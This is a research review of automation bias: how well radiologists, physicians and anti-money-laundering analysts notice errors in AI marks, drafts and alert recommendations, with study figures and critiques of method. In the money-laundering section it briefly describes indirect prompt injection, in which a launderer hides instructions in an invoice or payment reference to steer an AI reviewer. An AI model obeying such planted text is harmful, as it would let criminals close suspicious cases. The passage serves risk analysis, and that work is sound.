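Many commercial tools mark suspicious regions on the image instead of suggesting a grade. When such a tool misses a cancer, the radiologist sees no mark there. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how radiologists cope with such misses at the University of Nottingham. They recruited ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme in England, with a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a tool made by Lunit. A camera tracked their eye movements.

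The errors were real ones by an AI product on the market, but the researchers chose the cases so that the set would contain many of them. The tool had missed 14 cancers and marked the mammograms of 14 healthy women, so it was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, an error prevalence of 47%. In the other 32 cases, it had found 26 cancers and left the mammograms of six healthy women unmarked.

In this experiment, described in the first section, median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The typical reader found ten of these cancers alone and five or six with AI, an AI-caused miss rate of 32 percentage points. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes the unaided sensitivity as "32 percent higher". This understates the difference, because the number of cancers that the typical reader found fell by almost half with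 AI.

However, everyone read unaided first, and by the second round the readers may have become more reluctant to recall women for further tests. They also recalled fewer of the 14 healthy women with false marks, so specificity (the share of healthy women not recalled) rose from 21% to 39%. On the z scale used to calculate d′, the recall rate fell by about 0.8 for the missed cancers and 0.5 for these healthy women. A higher threshold for recall could therefore account for a good part of the lost sensitivity, and the AI may or may not have caused that higher threshold.

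The eye movements suggest that the AI did have an effect. On cancers the tool had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. They showed no such change on cases where the tool was right. If they had simply become quicker or more tired by the second round, the rate would probably have changed on those cases too. Taib and colleagues interpret the result as reduced search effort.

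Even so, reduced search is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye-tracking data explained the mechanism. Fixations fell by only about 6%, while the median number of cancers found fell by 45%. Some readers may well have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it. If so, telling radiologists to search the whole image would recover only some of the missed cancers.

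A smaller experiment, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, used the opposite order. Three radiologists read chest X-rays with boxes from the computer-aided detection (CAD) system in the first session and without them in the second. The reported percentages are consistent with 12 cases in which the AI had missed the abnormality and 96 in which it had found it, and the table converts the percentages to numbers of cases.

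| | AI missed the abnormality: correct without AI | AI missed the abnormality: correct with AI | AI found the abnormality: correct without AI | AI found the abnormality: correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 67 of 96 | 80 of 96 |
| Radiologist 2 | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 79 of 96 | 95 of 96 |
| Radiologist 3 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 61 of 96 | 82 of 96 |

The second radiologist accepted 99% of the AI's correct boxes and missed ten of the 12 abnormalities that the AI had missed. The other two accepted 83% and 85% of the correct boxes and did slightly better with AI than without it, even on the cases it had missed. Three readers are too few to establish a pattern, but this result would be expected if a habit of agreeing with the AI carried over to cases where it marks nothing. Across all 108 cases, the second radiologist was still right more often with AI (97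 times) than without it (87 times).

In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the AI flagged only 36% of the examinations, although half of the women had cancer, so the radiologists often saw something suspicious that the AI had not flagged. Between the session without AI and the session with it, radiologists across the two reading positions changed 168 opinions from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. In 111 of the 168 cases the woman was healthy and the change was right, but in the other 57 she had cancer.

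Almost all of these changes concerned doubtful findings. The radiologists had graded findings from 1 to 5 on a scale much like BI-RADS, and 161 of the 168 had a grade of 3. They rarely gave up a finding graded 4 or 5. They were also more likely to drop a cancer because of the AI when the cancer showed subtle signs, such as a slight distortion of the breast tissue, than when it showed small calcium deposits. Most of the cancers they lost after the final discussion were small. The number of invasive cancers they detected fell from 134 to 119 among those up to 15 millimetres and from 134 to 128 among larger ones.

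If a tester removes the AI's marks from obvious tumours, radiologists will notice most of the omissions, because they see these tumours with or without a mark. Only a test with subtle cancers can measure how far radiologists depend on the marks.

### Marks on harmless findings

A false mark at least gives the radiologist something to examine. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is the clearest test of false marks. Nine radiologists in Munich looked for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in arteries, in 20 brain scans, with and without a commercial AI tool. On ten of the scans, the tool had marked a harmless structure, such as a loop in a blood vessel. The researchers had chosen these cases from routine use of the tool, so the tool had made the errors itself, as in Nottingham.

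The readers first saw five examples in which the AI was right, and they were told to look at its marks before the original images. Both probably encouraged them to trust the AI. But each session mixed scans with AI and scans without it, so practice and fatigue are less likely to explain the results here than in Nottingham.

The three inexperienced readers had about a year or less of training in brain imaging. With AI, they became much less likely to rate the falsely marked vessels as certainly free of aneurysms. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan in 21 of 30 readings with the false marks, compared with nine of 30 without them. The very experienced readers recommended six follow-up scans with the marks and eight without. The three readers with intermediate experience shifted in the same direction as the inexperienced ones, but chance could explain so small a change.

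Some radiologists said they might act on an AI mark they did not believe. Two said they would feel compelled to order a follow-up for legal reasons, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. Another noted that referring doctors become uneasy about an AI finding and expect the radiologist to justify a different opinion. In such cases the radiologist detects the error but does not correct it.

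The same tool also helped the inexperienced readers find real aneurysms. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though the fall was not statistically significant. A hospital might accept more needless MRI scans to avoid missing an aneurysm, which can be fatal. In ordinary use, though, there would be many more needless scans for each aneurysm found. The researchers estimate that if 2% of patients have an aneurysm, only about one in nine of a typical tool's findings is real.

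In Nottingham, by contrast, readers did better with the tool than without it on the healthy women it had falsely marked. The most likely explanation is the score shown with each mark. Lunit's tool scores how suspicious a region is from 0 to 100, and in this experiment it displayed every region scoring at least 10. AuntMinnie reproduces one of the normal mammograms, with marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers reported a false finding on it without AI, and only two did with AI.

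Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used software from the same company and treated an examination as positive only if it scored 40 or more. By that standard, this woman's score of 35 was negative, and it might have reassured a reader who was already worried about her mammogram. The tool's "false positives" in Nottingham were therefore probably not all wrong advice from the reader's point of view. The images were also unusually deceptive. Without AI, the typical reader recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women, which left plenty of room for improvement.

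Radiologists may also be quite sceptical of false marks when they know that AI made them. Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from AI as one from a colleague, and they attribute the difference mainly to false marks. This is the best evidence that radiologists don't trust machines blindly, but the scepticism also led second readers to dismiss a mark that the AI had correctly placed on a cancer 13 times. Final decisions were less accurate after a first reading by AI (80.8%) than after one by a radiologist (85.0%), mainly because the AI made more false marks.

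### Missing marks compared with false marks

Only two of the experiments above compare readings made with marked or unmarked AI errors to unaided readings in more than one reader group or error type. Their outcomes are not identical, but the figures are still worth comparing, with the three chest X-ray readers and the nine aneurysm readers pooled separately.

| AI error | Images and readers | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
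|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer not marked | Mammograms, 10 readers | 71% | 39% |
| Abnormality not marked | Chest X-rays, 3 readers | 56% | 47% |
| Healthy tissue marked | Mammograms, 10 readers | 21% | 39% |
| Harmless vessel marked | Brain scans, 9 readers | 62% | 44% |

The figures for brain scans count a reader as correct only if they were certain that there was no aneurysm. The rows for mammograms are medians, and the other two are pooled counts. Because of these differences, the table does not establish that a missing mark is always worse than a false one. The largest loss came from missing marks, but that was also the experiment in which order might have mattered most.

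Sossavi and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their second readers found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%) and rejected 193 of 394 false marks (49%). These totals include first readings by both people and AI. They suggest that noticing what an earlier reader has missed is somewhat harder than dismissing what that reader has wrongly marked, whether the reader was a person or an AI.

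Radiologists may also be less careful about abnormalities the AI fails to mark. Many of the readers in the aneurysm experiment assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to find nearly everything, and worried little about what it might miss. The researchers did not test that assumption, since none of their cases had an aneurysm that the AI had missed. They note that published sensitivities for such tools range from 67% to 100%, so the assumption would be badly wrong for some products.

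If missing marks are the greater danger, manufacturers could lower the tool's threshold so that it marks more regions and misses fewer cancers. Taib and colleagues favour giving priority to reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks. They also say that the number of marks should not rise, because marks take time to check. Their readers spent a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. It is hard to miss fewer cancers without adding marks, since a lower threshold on the same software produces more of them. A radiologist who has to dismiss dozens of false marks a day may also begin to dismiss correct ones, as Sossavi and colleagues' readers did 13 times.

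### How far experience protects

More experienced radiologists were less influenced by wrong AI output in all three experiments that compared experience levels. In Dratsch's experiment, experienced radiologists gave the correct grade more than twice as often as beginners when the AI was wrong. In Milan, the least experienced pair followed 25 of 60 wrong suggestions that they saw before forming their own opinion, and the most experienced pair followed 18. In Munich, false marks had a large effect on the least experienced readers and no net effect on the most experienced.

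The most experienced groups in these experiments had five, two and three members, so the evidence about experts comes from ten people. In Milan, the gap between the most and least experienced pairs was seven readings, which one unusually trusting radiologist could have produced. The Munich result is compatible with a modest effect on experts that 30 readings were too few to detect. Experience probably helps, since the results consistently point in that direction, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

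Expertise may also help more against false marks than against missing ones. A specialist who sees a mark on a loop in a blood vessel can recognise the loop and dismiss the mark. When a mark is missing, the specialist has to find the abnormality as if there were no AI, while knowing that a usually reliable tool has found nothing there. The Nottingham readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed almost half of the cancers that they could find alone. No experiment described here compared beginners and experts on missing marks, so this is a conjecture, but a hospital would be unwise to assume that its senior staff will catch what the AI misses.

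Seniority is also only a rough guide to how a particular radiologist will behave. The three chest X-ray readers had similar scores without AI on the cases it missed, but their scores with AI ranged from two to eight out of 12. A hospital would learn more about how well its radiologists check an AI tool by testing each of them than by counting their years of service.

### Experiments in which AI helped

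Several recent experiments found that AI improved radiologists' overall performance. Hall (2025) describes one in which 12 radiologists with four to 32 years of screening experience read 150 mammograms. With AI, their AUC was 4% higher, but sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ. (AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case.) RSNA (2025) adds that the AI helped the radiologists focus more on suspicious areas. In *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography*, all four readers, including two trainees, improved in both sensitivity and specificity.

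These results are compatible with the harm others have measured, because they are averages over all cases and the AI was presumably right in most of them. Pesapane's team found both benefit and harm in the same six radiologists. Where the team had left the AI's suggestions unaltered, accuracy rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, but the radiologists also made errors by following some of the altered suggestions.

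Radiologists can also trust AI too little. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), eight radiologists diagnosed prostate cancer from MRI scans. For each of 75 cases, the radiologist made a diagnosis, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. The final answers were better than the initial ones but worse than the AI's predictions, because the radiologists too often kept their opinion when the AI was right. Their caution is understandable, since the AI's AUC on these cases was only 0.73.

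At least a month later, the same radiologists received a summary of their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy and that of the two together. They then read 100 cases with the AI's prediction visible from the start. They followed the AI more often, but their performance did not improve significantly. Knowing that the AI had been more accurate on average did not help them tell which of its predictions to reject.

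Dratsch's beginners and Chen and colleagues' radiologists may have responded differently because of how they saw themselves and the tool. The beginners had little confidence in their own grading and had just watched the AI succeed ten times in a row. The radiologists were practising specialists who had committed to a diagnosis before the AI gave its own. Circumstances also matter. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) varied one of them by telling six radiologists in some sessions that the AI's results would not stay on file.

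## Doctors checking AI-written reports and messages

A radiologist checking AI marks on a mammogram has the mammogram on the screen, but a doctor checking an AI-written discharge summary has to compare it with a patient record that can run to hundreds of sentences. If the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, every sentence in it may still be true, and the doctor will notice the omission only by remembering the allergy or finding it in the record.

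A reader can spot some errors in a text without checking its source. A radiology report has a findings section, which describes the images, and an impression, which gives the conclusion. If the findings describe a fracture in the left hand and the impression puts it in the right, the reader can tell that something is wrong without opening the X-ray.

### Proofreading radiology reports

Several teams have asked radiologists to proofread reports containing injected errors, usually to see whether a language model could do the proofreading instead. The teams did not present the reports as AI output, so the results show how well radiologists find errors in a text when that is their only task.

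Gertz and colleagues (2024) collected 200 X-ray, CT and MRI reports from one hospital and injected 150 errors into 100 of them. According to RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), two senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors on average. Two attending radiologists (qualified specialists) and two residents (trainees) averaged 80.0%.

Detection rates were lower in a 2026 study by Shen, Wu and colleagues, *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*. Twelve radiologists checked 100 Chinese-language emergency reports. Half of the reports contained errors, 64 in all. Individual radiologists caught between 36% and 94% of the errors. The table pools the published counts for the four radiologists at each grade.

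| Type of error | Number injected | Senior radiologists | Attending radiologists | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 12 | 75% | 67% | 44% |
| Wrong word or phrase inserted | 8 | 88% | 59% | 41% |
| Spelling | 14 | 77% | 64% | 54% |
| Left and right (or similar) confused | 18 | 88% | 75% | 57% |
| Other, such as wrong units or dates | 12 | 77% | 65% | 23% |

Residents caught fewer than a quarter of the errors in the last row, although some of these could matter to a patient. In one of the paper's examples, a liver lesion is 1.2 centimetres in the findings and 1.2 millimetres in the impression. The residents raised false alarms on only 2% to 5% of reports, so they weren't flagging errors at random.

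Individual detection rates for omissions ranged from 42% to 92%. According to the abstract, two residents caught 25% and 50% of "critical omissions", but their detailed counts are five and six out of 12, or 42% and 50%. Many of these omissions were also visible in the report itself. In one example, the findings describe fluid in the sinuses, but the impression reads "Normal study". In another, the word "no" is missing from "no fracture", so the omission creates a false statement.

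Shen and colleagues also tested three other radiologists on reports from two different hospitals, including 50 that had failed quality control. The errors in those 50 reports appear to have been genuine. The resident caught 62% of them and the attending radiologist 72%, a somewhat higher share than their counterparts had caught of the injected errors. This is weak evidence because there was only one reader at each grade, but it doesn't suggest that the injected errors were unusually easy to catch.

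Both experiments put errors in half of the reports. When Shen and colleagues ran an AI model over 800 unreviewed emergency reports, it found 117 genuine errors, or about one for every seven reports, though it may have missed others. Errors were therefore probably less common in routine work than in the experiments. Since people tend to miss a larger share of rare targets, radiologists may catch a smaller share of errors in routine proofreading than in these experiments.

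The difference between the two experiments is also a reason not to treat 80% or 90% as the normal detection rate for proofreading. Shen and colleagues cite a test on head CT reports in which human readers found only 33% to 69% of factual errors. They put reading time in the experiment by Gertz and colleagues at about 25 seconds per report, compared with 109 to 193 seconds for their own radiologists. Haste therefore probably does not explain the lower scores on the emergency reports, which may have been harder to check.

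### Editing AI drafts

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had one qualified radiologist and two residents each report on 20 chest CT scans, with access to the images. For half of the scans, they started from a draft that GPT-4 had written from the original report to simulate an AI reporting tool. For the rest, they started from a standard template describing a normal chest. The researchers had GPT-4 add one to three errors, including false and missed findings, to half of the drafts.

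The drafts cut the median reporting time by 24%, from 573 to 435 seconds. An independent radiologist counted clinically significant errors in the signed reports and found an average of 0.27 per report with the drafts and 0.38 with the template, a difference that was not statistically significant. Acosta and colleagues conclude that drafts can save time while maintaining accuracy.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. A rough 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from 0.45 fewer errors per report with drafts to 0.23 more. An increase of 0.23 would be more than half the template's error rate, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial loss of accuracy. Four of the seven researchers also worked part-time for the company a2z Radiology AI, and one of them had co-founded it.

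Acosta and colleagues also did not report how many of the injected errors the readers caught. The average of 0.27 corresponds to eight significant errors in 30 signed reports, and the drafts must have contained at least 15 or so injected errors. The readers probably corrected some of these, but others may have been too minor for the independent radiologist to count.

The template is also an unusual baseline because it describes a normal scan. When the scan is abnormal, the template is a draft with omissions, but radiologists know they have to correct it. The AI drafts came with abnormal findings highlighted, whether or not they were right. The highlighting would have drawn attention to false findings but not to abnormalities missing from the draft.

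Doctors did much worse in an experiment with messages to patients. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
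- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians missed, on average, about two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, judged by whether their edits removed the error. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four.

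Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each erroneous draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four of the 20 must have edited each draft but left the error in. A hospital that used edits as evidence of careful review would have counted those physicians as careful.

After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The experiment appears to have had no round without drafts, so it doesn't show how many physicians would have made the same mistakes alone. Doctors who knew the current vaccine guidance would rarely give outdated advice when writing from scratch, but some might well mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug when working from a short message.

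Real drafts may also have faults that this test did not cover. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, which found that AI-drafted replies often skipped follow-up questions. A physician who approved such a reply could miss a serious illness even if everything in the reply was accurate.

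### Catching errors that the AI made itself

Two more recent experiments had doctors check drafts containing a model's own mistakes. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, then an hour later began editing AI drafts for the same cases. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds when writing to 32 seconds when editing.

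The researchers found one fabrication in the 50 drafts, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. This correction rate of 83% is higher than the one-third in the patient-message experiment, but it is based on a single error, and its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%. The physicians had also written up the same patient earlier that day, which may have helped them notice a treatment that had not been given.

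Three other emergency physicians rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing which version they were reading. The edited notes scored higher than the handwritten ones for completeness and correctness, but slightly lower than the untouched AI drafts. Average correctness scores were 4.20 for handwritten notes, 4.38 for edited notes and 4.45 for drafts. Editing made the notes more concise, and the physicians who edited them may have cut details that the raters wanted. When drafts are already good, reviewers can therefore remove a serious error and still lower the average quality of the notes.

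The most informative recent test is a small one by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*. Three clinicians, all co-authors, did 75 reviews of summaries that the language model Llama 3.3 wrote from doctor–patient conversations and hospital records. They highlighted important source content that the summary left out, then edited the summary. In 37 reviews, they also saw automatic flags on sentences that might be false and on source content that might be missing from the summary.

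Without flags, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the hallucinated sentences. They spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review, which suggests they were not just skimming. But one clinician found only 20% of the omissions, while the other two found 63% and 70%.

The ground truth labels came from another language model, GPT-5, so some of these misses may be disagreements about what was important. When two clinicians labelled omissions independently, their agreement was 0.72 on one set of documents and 0.85 on the other, where 1 means identical labels. The clinicians in the review experiment highlighted about 33 source sentences per review, but GPT-5 had labelled only 15% of these as omissions. The clinicians either had a much broader idea of what a summary should contain or highlighted extra sentences to be safe.

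Bedi and colleagues report that the flags raised omission coverage to 79.0%. This figure includes every omission that the clinician or the software highlighted, even if the clinician ignored the flag. Coverage by the clinicians' own highlights rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. GPT-5 checked the edited summaries and found that the omission rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points with or without flags. Flagging more omissions therefore does not seem to have made the summaries more complete.

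### Proofreading compared with checking AI drafts

The proofreaders caught more errors than most of the doctors who checked AI drafts. The table leaves out the study by Acosta and colleagues, who gave no rate for individual errors.

| Experiment | What reviewers had to do | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gertz and colleagues | Find errors in radiology reports | 150 injected into 200 reports | 80% to 89% caught |
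| Shen and colleagues | Find errors in radiology reports | 64 injected into 100 reports | 45% caught by residents, 81% by senior radiologists |
| Biro and colleagues | Edit and send replies to patients | Four erroneous drafts out of 18 | About one-third corrected |
| Song and colleagues | Edit discharge notes | One fabrication by the AI in 50 drafts | Corrected by five of six physicians |
| Bedi and colleagues, without flags | Highlight missing content and edit summaries | The AI's own | 50% of omissions noticed, 47% of hallucinated sentences changed |

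Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. The experiments in the table don't test it either. They differ in much more than who wrote the text, so comparing them doesn't show whether doctors check AI-written text less carefully.

The proofreaders knew they were looking for errors, and half of their reports contained them. The primary care physicians were answering patients, and about a fifth of their drafts were wrong. Many of the errors in the reports were internal contradictions, but to correct the reply about the stomach bug, a physician had to recognise ketoacidosis from the patient's message and reject a plausible alternative. The proofreaders also got credit for noticing an error, while the physicians had to fix it.

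The instructions probably explain part of the gap, but the results from Bedi and colleagues suggest they don't explain all of it, because the clinicians in that study were looking for missing content and still highlighted only half of it. Having to compare a summary with a long source may matter at least as much as trust in AI, but it's hard to tell because the ground truth is disputed.

Testers could separate these explanations by giving two groups of doctors the same reports, with the same errors and instructions, and telling one group that a colleague wrote them and the other that AI did. The second group might defer less to the reports, since the radiologists tested by Sossavi and colleagues deferred less to AI than to a colleague.

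For now, the proofreading results are poor evidence that doctors will catch errors in AI drafts. The 89% from Gertz and colleagues is weak support for an AI messaging tool because the people tested were doing a different task. The one-third from Biro and colleagues is more relevant, but it comes from four errors and 20 physicians.

### Missing content compared with false content

Omissions matter because AI-written notes seem to contain a lot of them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of notes by AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the record. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in those audits. *For the record*, a narrative review of such tools, suggests that omissions may also be particularly hard to find.

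AI reviewers are clearly worse at detecting omissions than additions or alterations. Fox and colleagues made pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error, and had language models score both notes against the transcript of the consultation. The models gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the design, when the error was an addition or an alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%.

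The researchers say omissions are hard for a model to detect because, when asked whether anything is missing, it has no piece of text to check. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two versions still flagged only 37% of notes with omissions. A doctor could do the same, but making the list would use up much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

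Doctors have not shown such a large difference. The physicians tested by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Fox and colleagues infer from this that weakness at catching omissions is characteristic of machine reviewers, but the study's four drafts are weak evidence for that. In the proofreading experiment by Shen and colleagues, the 12 radiologists together caught 62% of omissions and 63% of insertions. Senior radiologists did better on insertions (88% against 75%), but the test had only eight insertions and 12 omissions. The clinicians tested by Bedi and colleagues also caught omissions and hallucinated sentences at similar rates, but highlighting a sentence takes less effort than rewriting one.

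Most of these omissions were also easier to find than a missing allergy in a long record. A radiologist could often spot them by comparing two parts of a short report, and a primary care physician had only to read the patient's message. Bedi and colleagues drew the conversations and hospital records in their reviews from collections averaging 52 and 115 sentences per document, respectively. They also tested their software on discharge records averaging 358 sentences, but did not ask the clinicians to search those. If omissions are harder for people to find, the difference should be largest in long records, but none of these experiments provides a detection rate for those.

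Even if doctors caught fabrications and omissions at the same rate, the two would not be equally harmful, because doctors also leave things out of their own notes. Song and colleagues found six omissions in their 50 AI drafts and checked whether the six physicians had included the missing items when writing by hand. The item was also missing from 21 of 36 handwritten notes (58%), which the researchers take as a sign that the items were not critical to safety. Doctors probably fabricate almost nothing when they write without AI, so the AI is likely responsible for a larger share of the fabrications that survive review than of the omissions.

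Doctors' feedback from live use can't show whether omissions are harder to catch. In a study of 384 hospital discharges, described in epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), physicians gave detailed safety feedback on 100 AI-written summaries. They reported omissions in 25% of summaries and hallucinations in 2%, according to TechTarget. The study describes the omissions as identifiable during physician review, but it could count only those that physicians identified. The 25% figure therefore shows that doctors notice omissions in ordinary work, but not how many they miss.

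To measure that, testers have to remove facts from drafts, which is hard because clinical notes repeat information. Fox and colleagues found that about a third of the facts they considered appeared in more than one place. They tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact, and only 71 of the edited notes passed their checks. Most of the others still contained the fact somewhere or no longer read naturally. Testers who delete only one sentence may mark a doctor down for missing an omission when the fact is still in the draft.

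## Anti-money-laundering analysts checking AI decisions on alerts

It is hard to measure how well anti-money-laundering (AML) analysts check AI recommendations, because a bank that wrongly closes an alert may never find out. Doctors, by contrast, often learn that they missed an illness when the patient comes back sicker. No published experiment appears to have had practising AML analysts review AI output containing injected errors, though banks may have run such tests privately.

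Two recent reviews point to a wider shortage of evidence. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) covers 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. Only three had any evidence about people using or reviewing the models' output, and one of those tested phishing warnings rather than analysts' work. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems* (Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues, 2025) likewise found few studies of how AML staff work with AI or regain trust in it after an error.

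### From alert to report

Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, used 23 interviews from 2020 and 2021 to study how one European bank handled alerts. The bank checked transactions against 70 to 100 rules, and any transaction that met a rule's conditions raised an alert. Analysts, whom the bank called investigators, either closed the alert with a written comment or passed it to a more advanced team. That team could combine several alerts into one case, which it either closed or reported to the authorities in a suspicious activity report (SAR). Gerlings and Constantiou cite estimates that over 90% of alerts are false positives and that about 5% of investigations end in a SAR.

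To reduce analysts' workload, the bank built a model that gave alerts from some of the simpler rules a score from 1 to 100, based on how unusual they were. The bank tried two ways of using the scores. In one, the software closed the lowest-scoring alerts without showing them to an analyst, which cut the workload by about 20%. In the other, the software labelled each alert as low, medium or high risk, and the analyst decided what to do.

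Language models can now do some of the research and writing too. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes a tool that searches the web for damaging news about a customer and produces a risk score with reasons. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), AI agents draft the narrative part of a SAR and another AI agent checks the draft. That check tests the software but doesn't show whether an analyst would notice an error that all the agents missed.

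Analysts can correct only the AI decisions they see, so their detection rate doesn't apply to alerts that software closes by itself. A bank that relies on human review as a safeguard should therefore say which AI decisions a person reviews.

### Suspicious cases that the AI recommends closing

An AI tool that wrongly recommends escalating an alert wastes some time, but the next team will review the case. If the tool wrongly recommends closing an alert and the analyst agrees, the investigation normally ends. The bank may return to the alert if the same customer looks suspicious again later, but by then the money may be gone.

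Suppose the AI recommends closing 9,000 alerts, 50 of which are truly suspicious, and the analysts who check these recommendations catch 40% of the errors. These figures are invented.

error prevalence = 50 / 9,000 = 0.56%

suspicious alerts caught = 40% × 50 = 20

suspicious alerts closed = 50 − 20 = 30

One recommendation in 180 is wrong, so an analyst who handles 30 a day would see a wrong one about every six working days. In a laboratory test with 30% wrong outputs, errors would be 54 times as common. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so such a test would probably overestimate the share of errors that this bank's analysts catch.

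Analysts who catch the 20 suspicious alerts may also escalate many innocent ones. If they wrongly escalate 5% of the 8,950 alerts that the AI was right to close, they send on about 450 innocent alerts, and only about 4% of the alerts they escalate are suspicious. A manager who saw only that 4% figure might tell them to escalate fewer alerts, and they would then probably catch fewer of the 20 suspicious ones.

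Criminals may also cause some of the errors deliberately. Gabani points out that case records can contain text written by an attacker, which exposes AI tools to indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document steer the model. A launderer could put such instructions in an invoice or a payment reference. The AI's worst mistakes might then be concentrated in cases involving the most capable criminals, and a test with randomly altered outputs would not reproduce that pattern.

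Some analysts at the European bank thought the risk label affected their work. One told Gerlings and Constantiou that "knowing about this scale absolutely influences the way I would treat an alert". Another thought a score might help some people decide but could also bias them. Gerlings and Constantiou suggest that the bank either hide the score from analysts or explain it better. Their interviews show that such bias is plausible, but the study did not measure how often a low score led an analyst to close a suspicious alert.

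### Ground truth in financial crime

To calculate a detection rate, testers need to know how many suspicious alerts the analysts closed, and banks don't have that number. Even when a bank files a SAR, it rarely learns the outcome. Gerlings and Constantiou cite an estimate that law enforcement investigates 10% of SARs. Using the 5% estimate above, 1,000 alerts would lead to about 50 SARs and five official investigations. No one outside the bank would normally review the 950 alerts that didn't lead to a SAR.

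Testers can partly avoid the problem by asking a panel of experienced investigators whether they would find the file suspicious. This is enough because a bank has to report suspicious transactions without having to prove that anyone laundered money. The panel is still an imperfect ground truth, since the test would count a file as innocent if a new laundering method fooled every member.

Testers can use past money-laundering cases that a court or an official investigation has confirmed. These cases are realistic, but they are probably easier to detect than the ones banks miss, because all of them were caught. The files may also contain evidence that emerged after the alert, so testers have to remove it and check that what remains would still justify suspicion.

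Testers can also construct cases, choosing the laundering method and how well to hide it. The main difficulty is inventing a believable history for the customer. An analyst at the European bank described looking at where a customer lives and which shops they use, so an account without that history would look like a test.

The innocent cases need the same care. If an analyst closed an alert three years ago and nothing happened, the customer may have been innocent or may have laundered money without being caught. A tester who assumed innocence could record a false alarm against an analyst who had spotted real laundering.

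### Quality checks and sanctions screening

At the European bank, a dedicated team reviewed the alerts that the software had closed by itself, to see whether the model stayed within the level of risk the bank had accepted. These checks tested only the software, because no analyst had handled those alerts, and Gerlings and Constantiou give no error rate from them. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) describes a bank with a similar division of labour, in which quality assurance analysts assessed the model's output and the analysts who monitored transactions generally did not.

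A bank could test analysts and software together by having a second person re-examine alerts that analysts had closed on the AI's recommendation, but this would require a large sample. In the worked example, the analysts close about 8,530 alerts, 30 of them suspicious. A random sample of 300 would contain one suspicious alert on average and would have about a one-in-three chance of containing none. Finding no suspicious alerts in the sample would therefore be only weak evidence that the analysts were catching the AI's errors. The second reviewer should not know what the AI recommended, because they might otherwise make the same mistake as the analyst for the same reason.

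Sanctions screening is easier to test because the software compares customers' names with a list of people and companies under sanctions. A supervisor can give a bank synthetic records, some with listed names copied exactly and others with changed spelling or word order, and count how many the software flags. To test the analysts too, the supervisor would have to pass the flagged names to staff who did not know the records were synthetic, and count how many true matches the staff dismissed.

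Even then, the result would be weak evidence about transaction alerts, because deciding whether two names belong to the same person is a much narrower task than deciding whether a year of payments makes sense.

### The experiment at a Georgian bank

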